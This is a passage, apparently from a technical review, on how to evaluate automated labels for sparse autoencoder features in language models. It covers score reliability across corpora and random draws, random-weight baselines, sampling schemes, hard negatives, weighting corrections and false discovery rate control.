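The label in the first row still carries some information, since a passage it flags is 18 times as likely as an average one to activate the feature. But the label describes text that is roughly 500 times as common as the text the feature responds to.

The scorer may have wrongly flagged some passages even though the label was right. Puri and colleagues compared language models' judgments of whether a passage contains a concept. GPT-4o mini, a common scorer, disagreed with the larger GPT-4o on 6.6% of the passages GPT-4o had judged not to contain the concept. With an error rate near that, even a perfect label for a rare feature would seem to have very low precision on ordinary text.

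### Test passages that hide mistakes

Tests that use random inactive passages often miss labels that are too broad, because those passages rarely contain anything a broad label would wrongly cover. In EleutherAI's example, a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" occurs in one passage in 200 and the feature is active in one in 2,000. The label "the word 'stop'" then has a precision of only 10%. But if a test uses ten random inactive passages, there is a 96% chance that none contains "stop", in which case the label would get a perfect score. Including inactive passages that contain "stop" would reveal the mistake.

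A label that wrongly flags 5% of inactive passages has a 60% chance of making no mistakes on ten random inactive passages. A test would need about 3,000 such passages to have a 95% chance of catching a label that wrongly flags 0.1% of them.

Taking active passages only from the top activations makes labels that are too narrow look accurate. The invented feature A was active mostly on "boat", but "catamaran" made up 97% of its top 20 activations. If the test takes its active passages from those 20 and the scorer rejects every inactive passage, the label "catamarans" has a balanced accuracy of about 0.985. If the active passages are instead a random sample of the feature's activations, the label matches only 1% of them and its balanced accuracy is 0.505, barely above chance.

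Many tests have both weaknesses. The detection test of van der Ben and colleagues, for example, compares a feature's ten strongest passages with ten random ones. Zhang and Wang's ranking test, which is based on how strongly passages activate a feature, avoids some of these problems.

### Does a label get the same score twice?

A score can't reveal a wrong label if it changes a great deal whenever researchers repeat the test. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues published an experiment on how much scores depend on arbitrary choices. They used SAEs for one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and scored about 250 features per test by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They varied four things, one at a time:

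- **Corpus:** a general collection of text called the Pile, web pages from a collection called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
- **Random draw:** five samples of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest, with a new label for each sample.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original label and three paraphrases of it.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. To measure agreement, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

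$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores for the same feature. If features typically differ by 0.1 and repeated scores for one feature also vary by 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. If the repeated scores vary by 0.2 instead, the ICC is 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of at least 0.75 good. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature differ at least as much as scores for different features.

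Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Random draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

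Detection scores agree well when a different explainer writes the label (0.747 and 0.846), but hardly at all when the passages change (0.178 and 0.071). The explainer and wording tests kept the same passages, so their higher agreement suggests that a score depends more on the passages than on which explainer wrote the label or how it was worded.

Part of the reason is that each test is small. With ten active and ten inactive passages, one changed judgment moves a detection score by 0.05. The standard deviation of detection scores across features within a single draw was also about 0.05, so one or two changed judgments can move a feature from average to among the best.

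The ICCs for simulation across draws are harder to interpret because something about each draw, perhaps a shared random seed, probably moved the scores of most features together. This ICC counts such a shift as disagreement. The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 in Apertus. If each draw were just a random choice of passages, averages over so many features should hardly change, and the two models' averages would be unlikely to follow the same pattern. Judging by the published averages, removing the shift would still leave an ICC of only about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, so a feature's simulation score hardly repeats from one draw to the next, with or without the shift. Average detection scores stayed between 0.60 and 0.63, so detection doesn't have this problem.

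A shared shift also can't affect which features rank highest within a draw. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws and reported the overlap relative to chance. Converted to counts, this is about how many of the ten features two draws had in common:

| Score | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fuzzing | 2.3 | 2.6 |
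| Purity | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Expected by chance | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The overlap is near chance for every score except fuzzing, so a researcher who used one of the other scores to pick the ten best-labeled features for closer study would probably get an almost completely different list from another draw. Fuzzing has more overlap, but van der Ben and colleagues consider it the least reliable score overall because it changes so much even when only the wording changes.

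Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora, but this average hides poor agreement between the corpora on the scores of individual features.

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation comes from each choice. SAE design accounted for at most 3% in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus. (The paper's main text gives somewhat different shares from its detailed table.) The four choices together accounted for far more. This comparison favors the four choices because it adds them together and one of them includes switching from ordinary text to computer code. Still, a small difference in average score between two SAE designs is weak evidence if the studies used different passages.

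### When a label changes with the corpus

Reliable scores can still disagree between corpora. A feature for legal terms might deserve a good score on court documents and a poor one on computer code, which contains few legal terms. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that such a difference in content can't easily explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, since both are general collections of text. In both models, the ten features with the best simulation scores on one corpus overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict.

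Their examples also show that a stable score can hide a change of label. One feature in Apertus received these labels:

| Corpus | Label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Headings, titles, or introductory sections | 0.68 |
| C4 | Descriptions of physical properties, processes, or characteristics of objects | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Attribution of statements, observations, or beliefs | 0.82 |
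| GitHub code | Assembly language code, including comments | 0.82 |

These labels have almost nothing in common, but each scored well on the corpus it came from. This looks like the interpretability illusion in BERT. The scores didn't reveal the disagreement between the labels because each test used the same kind of text the label came from.

Different labels for the same feature sometimes reflect a shared idea. A feature in Pythia responded to bacteria and disease in three corpora and to computer viruses in code, so it might represent infection in general. A score from any one corpus can't distinguish this case from the one in Apertus.

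The experiment tests whether a score repeats (reliability), not whether it measures how good a label is (validity). The "catamarans" label for feature A would get a high score on almost every draw from the top 20, so its score would be reliable but misleading. An unreliable score can't be a valid measure of an individual label, but an average of such scores over many features can still be informative. The results are also limited to one layer of each model, one scorer, and draws from strong activations.

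### Scoring labels with embeddings

Paulo and colleagues also proposed embedding scoring, which takes less computation because no language model has to judge each passage. A separate model turns the label and each test passage into vectors. If the label is good, its vector should be closer to the vectors of passages that activate the feature than to the vectors of passages that don't. The score is the probability that a random activating passage is closer to the label than a random non-activating one, so a label no better than chance scores 0.5.

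Embedding scoring avoids some of a language model's errors of judgment, but the choice of passages can still hide mistakes. A label about boats in general would score well even for a feature active only on "catamaran", because the label's embedding would be close to those of passages about catamarans and far from those of random passages about cooking or football. Embeddings mostly reflect a passage's topic, so they are probably also a poor test for features that respond to punctuation or word fragments.

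Embeddings can also be used to check whether two labels for the same feature agree. Van der Ben and colleagues found that labels can agree by this measure and still get very different scores. For one feature in Pythia, all five draws led to nearly identical labels about algebraic equations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.964, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

High similarity between two labels is not good evidence that they mean the same thing. One feature received labels about titles, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly language, yet their average similarity was 0.814. The average for all features across corpora was only slightly higher, at 0.84 in Pythia and 0.82 in Apertus.

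### Good scores from untrained models

A label can also be accurate without showing that the model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights. One version had the model's weights from before training. In another, they replaced the weights in each matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In a third, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead and left the language model intact.

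Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as models got larger.

Word identity could explain these scores. Even a random network receives the same vector each time a token occurs. Its layers arbitrarily mix in information from other tokens, but enough of the original vector can remain for an SAE to give the token its own feature. In a version of the largest model with random weights and embeddings, one feature in layer 24 was active only on "vegetables". Its label named the word and scored 0.96. The label is correct, but the feature only shows that the network distinguishes between words.

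Heap and colleagues also tested a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so the model had no consistent way to recognize a word. The labels then scored close to chance. This result supports the explanation, although the control also prevents the model from processing the text in any other way.

They suggest that a random network preserves structure already present in its input. Suppose an input vector is a combination of a few features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

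$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few features are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can often still find them. Real networks also include steps that this equation leaves out. In simpler experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can even make their input look sparser, but they did not establish which effect matters more.

One proposed way to distinguish trained from random models is to measure how abstract their features are. The rough measure is token entropy, with each token weighted by the feature's total activation on it. It uses only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, so it can miss tokens that activate the feature more weakly.

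Token entropy increased in later layers of trained models, as we'd expect if features become more abstract, but stayed low in random models. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature represents a concept, because features in the control also had high entropy and their labels were useless. In random models, features with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had a group of features with both high entropy and good labels, and these are the best candidates for representing concepts.

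Some of the other labels look wrong despite high scores. One feature in a random network was active on "hand", and three of the five passages shown for it contained "On the other hand". Its label, about body parts and objects held in the hand, scored 0.917. Another was active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple", but its label, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946. In the trained model, a label about words starting with "Re" scored 0.961 for a feature whose examples were mostly names starting with "Kre".

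A few of these labels might fit passages that the paper doesn't show, but Chen found that a high score can also come from something other than the label.

### Do similar passages activate the feature?

Another way to test a feature is to write new passages that resemble its examples and see whether they activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) do this without a label in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collect 15 passages, ten from the top activations and five chosen at random with a preference for strong activations. GPT-4.1 mini then writes ten passages similar to these. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

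One study tested 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. It measured each feature's sensitivity, which is how often the feature was active on new passages much like its own examples. Most features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

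To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed human readers several of a feature's examples and one more passage, without saying where it came from. The generated passages were good imitations, at least to human readers. The readers rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% (20 of 24) of genuine activating passages.

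A feature with low sensitivity might respond to something too subtle for readers to notice, or to an arbitrary part of a concept, for example because of feature absorption. In both cases, a label describing what the examples appear to share will be too broad.

In early experiments, Tian and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 mini the feature's label along with the examples, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that the labels were sometimes too general, a mistake that random inactive passages tend to hide.

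The 6% figure covers only fairly common features that respond to short passages. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, as well as features that often stopped being active when they shortened the examples to about 20 tokens. These rules removed 79% of the sampled features. The test also can't detect a label that is too narrow. For feature A, GPT-4.1 mini would write passages about catamarans, nearly all of which would activate it, and the test wouldn't check whether "boat" does too.

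Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues accounted for feature frequency.

### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

A low score doesn't show whether a feature has no clear meaning or has one that the label misses. FADE, the method of Puri and colleagues, helps to separate these cases by using several scores at once. Besides purity, there are three:

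- **Clarity:** a language model writes passages based on the label, and these should activate the feature more than random natural passages do.
- **Responsiveness:** natural passages that contain the concept should activate the feature more than those that don't.
- **Faithfulness:** increasing or reversing the feature's activation should make the model write about the concept more often.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If $a_c$ is the activation on a random passage with the concept and $a_n$ is the activation on a random passage without it, the score is

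$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

The score is 0 if passages with and without the concept activate the feature equally, and 1 if every passage with the concept activates it more. Because the score uses an absolute value, a label also scores well if its concept consistently lowers the activation.

One feature in their examples responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the strongly activating passages contain "belt" and few other passages mention one. Clarity is low because a language model given the label writes passages about belts in general, which don't activate the feature. This pattern suggests that the feature is fine and the label is too broad.

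Another feature has a label that describes its main concept but has low purity, because other things also activate the feature strongly. Puri and colleagues interpret this feature as polysemantic. But an incomplete label can also cause low purity. A label that named only one of a feature's two triggers would have low purity, although adding the second trigger would make it accurate by FADE's standard.

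Improving the label is a more direct way to find out. Puri and colleagues wrote new labels for features in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with the labels on Neuronpedia:

| SAE | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
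| 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The new labels score higher on all three measures, so at least some of the low scores came from poor labels rather than poor features. But Puri and colleagues used FADE to refine their prompts, which gave their labels an advantage on this test.

A single score can miss such problems. Puri and colleagues also examined published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer trained to produce labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

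Clarity is also lower in the larger SAE for both sets of labels. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the concepts harder to describe. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that the features themselves may be part of the cause, since sensitivity also fell in larger SAEs and their test doesn't use labels.

Testing both clarity and sensitivity on the same feature could help distinguish these explanations. If passages written from the label don't activate the feature but passages written from its examples do, the problem is probably the label. If neither set activates it, rewriting the label from the same examples is unlikely to help.

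## Which sampling and statistical corrections help?

Each correction addresses a particular error, so a label can still be wrong after several have been applied. Two have the best support. Sampling passages from a feature's whole range of activations makes labels slightly better on average, and testing labels on harder passages lowers scores that ordinary tests inflate. Other corrections, such as limiting how many passages contain the same word, are supported mostly by arithmetic.

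### Sampling the whole range of activations

Quantile sampling addresses the bias of top activations. The researcher sorts all of a feature's activations by strength, divides them into equal-sized groups (called deciles if there are ten), and draws the same number of passages from each.

The invented feature A is active on "boat" 10,000 times and on "catamaran" 100 times, with mean activations of 5 and 8. Each decile holds 1,010 activations. The top decile contains about 95 of the "catamaran" activations, but even there more than 90% are on "boat". These are the average numbers of passages with each word under three ways of sampling:

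| Passages shown to the explainer | "Catamaran" | "Boat" | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 19.4 | 0.6 | Catamarans |
| Four from each decile | 0.4 | 39.6 | Boats |
| Top ten, plus five from each quartile | 10.1 | 19.9 | Boats, especially catamarans |

Quantile sampling corrects the main error, but about two-thirds of the time none of the 40 passages contains "catamaran", so the explainer can't identify the word that activates the feature most. The mixed sample in the last row, which Delisle and Tan used for their own labels, avoids both problems here.

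Paulo and colleagues compared sampling methods directly, using more than 500 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They tested each label on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each decile. These are the median scores:

| Passages behind the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
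| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Quantile sampling raised the median score by 0.04 on fuzzing and 0.02 on detection, small gains compared with the differences between features. Labels from top activations were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more weak activations. They also had the best embedding scores, perhaps because narrow, concrete labels resemble the passages more closely.

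EleutherAI had already found in GPT-2 that labels written from the top examples scored worse than labels written from the whole range of activations. It pointed out that a label should score higher when the passages used to write it resemble the passages used to test it. Both comparisons tested labels on the whole range, which favors quantile sampling. That is the right test for a label meant to describe all of a feature's activations, but a researcher who only cares about the strongest ones might prefer a label written from the top examples.

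The choice of passages can change an individual feature's score much more than it changes the median. Including weak activations can complete a pattern or hide it. Paulo and colleagues describe one feature whose top passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Passages from the whole activation range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and led to a broader label that scored 0.93. For another feature, the top passages led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while random passages led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession that scored 0.54.

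A researcher could write both labels and keep the one that scores better, which doubles the labeling work. The chosen label then needs a second test on new passages, because the better of two scores is partly luck. Showing the explainer more passages also helps. Going from 10 to 40 passages raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, a slightly larger gain than switching from top to quantile sampling gave. Using 60 passages was no better than using 40.

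### When one word or one corpus fills the sample

Limiting the number of passages per word prevents a common or strongly activating word from displacing the others. With a limit of ten, the top 20 passages for feature A contain ten with "catamaran" and ten with "boat". The same limit helps with feature B, where "boat" would otherwise fill all 20 places, leaving none for "catamaran".

A researcher who limits the number of passages per word has to count "boat" and "boats" as one word, or variants of a single word will still fill the sample. The limit also doesn't separate a word's senses, because ten passages with "bank" could all be about lenders. The limit may help less with real features, many of which respond to far more than two words.

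Using several corpora reduces the risk that a label fits only one kind of text. It also makes more features testable. In Paulo and colleagues' largest SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features were never active in 10 million tokens of one web collection. Only 1% were never active in a sample of the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data. The median detection score was similar, at 0.74 on the web collection and 0.76 on the Pile. In the experiment by van der Ben and colleagues, 258 Pythia features were active at least once in the Pile and 215 in Wikipedia.

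Each corpus requires another run of the model. The researcher should draw the same number of passages from each corpus. Otherwise, the one with the strongest activations will supply most of them. Using more corpora shows that a label changes with the text, but not which version is right. Neuron 221 in BERT would still get three labels, and someone would have to decide whether those labels share an idea.

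### Weighting passages by their chance of selection

Limits and mixed samples distort how common each word appears to be. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving each passage a weight of 1 over its chance of selection. Let $\pi_i$ be that chance for passage $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the passage contains "boat" and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of "boat" among the feature's activations, based on a sample $S$, is

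$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} y_i / \pi_i}{\sum_{i \in S} 1 / \pi_i}$$

Suppose a researcher draws ten random passages for each of feature A's two words. Each "boat" passage had a 10 in 10,000 chance of being drawn, so its weight is 1,000. Each "catamaran" passage had a 10 in 100 chance, so its weight is 10. Half the sample contains "boat", but weighting gives "boat" its correct share of $10{,}000/10{,}100$, or 99%.

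Weighting can't rescue a sample of top activations. The numerator's average over many samples is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}\right] = \sum_{i:\, \pi_i > 0} \pi_i \cdot \frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i:\, \pi_i > 0} y_i$$

The sum on the right covers only passages that could have entered the sample. If the researcher keeps the top 20, each of those passages has a sampling probability of 1 and all others have 0. The 20 weights are therefore equal, and the estimate for "catamaran" is still 97%. Drawing at random from the top 100 widens the range only a little, since the estimate then describes those 100 passages, where "catamaran" makes up 63%.

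Adding some random passages solves this problem but can make the estimate very noisy. Suppose the researcher keeps feature A's top 20 passages and adds 40 random ones from the other 10,080, each with a weight of 252. The estimated share of "catamaran" is correct on average, at 1%. But the estimate is about 0.2% if none of the 40 contains the word, which happens 73% of the time, and about 2.7% if one does.

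Another approach is to train a model to label new features without using passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to write a label. However, the training labels came from Neuronpedia and were based on top activations, and the test measured agreement with Neuronpedia's labels. With the largest model, about 56% of labels agreed in a carefully filtered sample from across the dictionary. If the reference label for feature A were "catamarans", repeating that mistake would count as agreement. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct.

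### Importance sampling for human ratings

A random sample can include any passage, but human raters then spend most of their time on passages unrelated to the label. Importance sampling selects informative items more often and weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to neurons in two image-recognition models.

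They wanted the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the label's concept across a whole collection of images. Let $z_i$ be the activation on image $i$ and $c_i$ the rating of whether the image shows the concept, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation over $N$ images is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i c_i$$

Having three raters judge every image for one label would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheap but often useless. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, 90 random images have a 91% chance of including none.

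The estimate varies least if the chance of choosing an image is proportional to $|z_i c_i|$. The ratings $c_i$ are unknown before anyone has looked at the images, so Oikarinen and colleagues used guesses $\hat{c}_i$ from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text:

$$q_i \propto |z_i \hat{c}_i + \varepsilon|$$

They added the small constant $\varepsilon = 0.001$ so that every image would have some chance of selection. After raters have labeled the $n$ chosen images, the estimate is

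$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1}{N q_i}\, z_i c_i$$

This method needed 30 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach about the same accuracy, both in simulations and in a small study with paid raters. Choosing images by activation alone also beat random sampling, but by less.

A separate problem is that the paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two raters both report it in an image, the chance that it is present is only 31%, because images without the concept are so much more common. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with SigLIP's prediction, which reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two methods cut the cost of testing 1,000 labels from an estimated $108,000 to $720. In tests, the correlations estimated at this budget typically differed from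 the true values by 12% to 16%.

Of the five methods in this study, the only one designed to explain a neuron's whole range of activations scored highest. Its labels had an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for the others. The methods also differed in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence against relying on top activations. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that labels based on top activations might do better for SAE features, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do.

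The formulas don't depend on images, so the same approach should work for text if a model that uses little compute can predict which passages fit a label. The saving could be quite different, because it depends on how good those predictions are.

### Comparing a label with a lookup table

A label that names a concept can score well even if the feature only detects a few words. A lookup table that predicts activation from the current token alone is a useful baseline for catching this. The table's entry for token $w$ is the feature's average activation $a_i$ over the $N_w$ occurrences of that token, measured on text the researcher won't use for the test:

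$$T(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{i:\, w_i = w} a_i$$

With enough text, no other prediction based only on the token has a smaller squared error.

Suppose feature A's corpus has 3.2 million tokens, including 5,000 occurrences of other boat words, such as "canoe" and "dinghy", on which the feature is inactive. To score a label, predict one fixed activation on every word it covers and zero on the rest. The correlations with the real activations are:

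| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.98 |
| Label "boats" | 0.80 |
| Label "catamarans" | 0.15 |

Quantile sampling produced the label "boats", which is much better than "catamarans", but the table shows it is still wrong. The feature detects two particular words, not other words for boats.

The correlation is much lower for a feature that depends on context, like EleutherAI's feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If this feature is active on a tenth of the occurrences of "stop", always at the same strength, the table's correlation is only $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. A label that describes the context correctly could get close to 1.

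The table takes little extra work because the researcher has already recorded the activations. But if the table and a label score equally well, the result is hard to interpret, because a feature for a real concept can also be predictable from its words. Testing on words missing from the table would help, since a feature for boats in general should also be active on a missing word such as "canoe".

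EleutherAI tested for word detectors more directly. It selected features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones. If a feature is still active in almost all of these nonsense sequences, it responds to the word alone. A substantial share of features in GPT-2's early layers did so.

Comparing two scores for the same label can also show whether it gets the words or the context wrong. Paulo and colleagues describe a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, which marks individual tokens, but 0.43 on detection, which uses whole passages. The label identified the right kind of word but gave too little information about where the feature is active.

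### Hard negatives

Hard negatives are inactive passages that closely resemble active ones, for example because they contain the same word. They can reveal that a label is too broad, which random inactive passages usually don't. Suppose a researcher tests the label "the word 'stop'" for the "stop" feature. If all ten inactive passages contain "stop", the scorer accepts all of them, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5.

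A score based only on hard negatives exaggerates how often a label fails on ordinary text. Weighting can correct for this. Suppose the feature is active in a share $p$ of passages and the label catches a share $r$ of those. The researcher divides the inactive passages into groups, where group $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of all passages and the label wrongly flags a share $q_s$ of it. The label's precision is then

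$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + \sum_s p_s q_s}$$

In every 2,000 passages, one activates the feature and nine contain "stop" without activating it, so the label "the word 'stop'" again has a precision of 10%. A few passages from each group are enough to reveal the problem but not to measure precision exactly. If the label wrongly matched even 0.1% of the remaining passages, its precision would fall to about 8%.

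Delisle and Tan measured how much easier random passages are than hard negatives. They labeled 100 random features from each of eight SAEs, one per language model, and scored the labels by the area under the ROC curve. The hard negatives were passages on which the labeled feature was inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction was active. The average score fell from 0.79 with random passages to 0.68 with hard negatives. When they swapped the explainer and the scorer, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The largest fall was for Gemma 2 9B, from 0.83 to 0.68.

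Even a correct label can get one of these lower scores. If an SAE divides one concept between two nearly identical features, no short label may be able to separate them. EleutherAI, which tried a similar test in 2024, also warned that similar features are sometimes active together, so researchers have to check that the labeled feature is inactive on each negative example.

A language model can also write hard negatives. In *SAGE* (2025), an AI agent forms several hypotheses about a feature and tests each with short sentences, including some that should not activate it, such as "She left for Paris." *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a label to generate texts that should activate the feature strongly and texts that should activate it weakly, then compares the average peak activations of the two sets. Such texts can test a specific doubt about a label, but they may differ from the text that normally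 activates the feature.

### Comparing similar features

Two SAEs can have different average label scores just because one has a larger share of features that fire often. Suppose labels in both SAEs score 0.9 for rare features and 0.7 for frequent ones. If 80% of the features in one SAE are rare and 40% in the other, the averages are 0.86 and 0.78, even though the labels are equally good at each firing rate.

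Researchers can avoid this by comparing features with similar firing rates, as Zhang and Wang did when they tested whether dominant features have worse labels. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen features, takes a simpler approach and groups 205 features by firing rate. It leaves out features active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, so its results don't cover the most and least frequently active features.

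Matching features by firing rate doesn't control for how common their words are or how many meanings those words have. It can also hide a real drawback if one design produces more features that fire very often and have poor labels, as Quirke and colleagues found with binary features. It therefore makes sense to report the overall average as well as the matched comparison.

Researchers also have to decide which features to label. Zhang and Wang note that a uniform random sample may include too few of the dominant features that contribute most to what the model does. But when features are ranked by importance, massive activations fill the top of the ranking with features that rarely recur in another training run. Delisle and Tan removed the direction that those activations dominate, retrained the SAEs, and labeled the 100 most important features before and after. In GPT-2, the average label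 score rose from 0.47 to 0.73 with one explainer and from 0.67 to 0.72 with the other. Scores also rose in four other models but fell by about 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Repeating the random draw

Repeating a test on new passages shows how much of a score is due to chance. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check with two thresholds as a minimum for comparing scores. The intraclass correlation (ICC) across repeated draws should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between the highest-scoring features in different draws should be at least twice what chance would produce. None of the four scores they tested met the ICC threshold in either model.

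Averaging over several draws makes scores more reliable. If the errors in different draws are independent and a single draw has an ICC of $R$, the average of $K$ draws has an ICC of

$$R_K = \frac{KR}{1 + (K-1)R}$$

For detection, $R$ was 0.178 in Pythia and 0.071 in Apertus. By this formula, reaching 0.5 would take 5 draws in Pythia and 14 in Apertus, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 and 40, which is a lot of extra computation for a large dictionary. Each draw in the experiment also produced a new label, so the average describes how well a feature can be labeled rather than how good any one label is.

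Van der Ben and colleagues also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they chose passages, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. These details help readers judge whether two studies' scores are comparable, though reporting them doesn't improve the labels.

### Testing thousands of features at once

When researchers test thousands of labels, some bad ones will pass by luck. Suppose a test has ten active and ten inactive passages, and the scorer picks answers at random. It will get at least 15 of the 20 right 2.1% of the time. Out of 10,000 worthless labels, about 207 would therefore reach an accuracy of 0.75 or higher.

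The usual solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the labels that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts with each label's p-value, the probability of a score at least that high by chance. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

and keeps the first $k$ labels. Here $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, and the tests should be independent or nearly so. Suppose $q$ is 10% and 3,000 of the 10,000 labels get at least 15 passages right. The limit is then 0.03, so all 3,000 pass. If only 1,000 labels do that well, the limit is 0.01, and labels with exactly 15 right no longer pass.

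Correlations between feature activations make this harder. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used knockoffs, a method designed for correlated features, to test which features of an SAE for Pythia-70M help predict whether a movie review is positive. The method needs more reviews than features, so with 4,096 reviews, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768.

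For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy, the knockoff. It has the same correlations with the other features, but the method creates it without using the reviews' sentiment. A classifier then receives all the features and all the copies. If $\beta_j$ is the weight that the classifier gives feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight of its copy, the feature's statistic is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

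For a useless feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method keeps every feature with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + |\{j : W_j \leq -t\}|}{\max\left(1,\, |\{j : W_j \geq t\}|\right)} \leq q$$

With $q = 0.1$, Enkhbayar kept 129 features, so on average no more than about 13 of them should be false positives. This bound is guaranteed only if the model of how the features are distributed is accurate. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which fits SAE features only roughly because their activations are often exactly zero.

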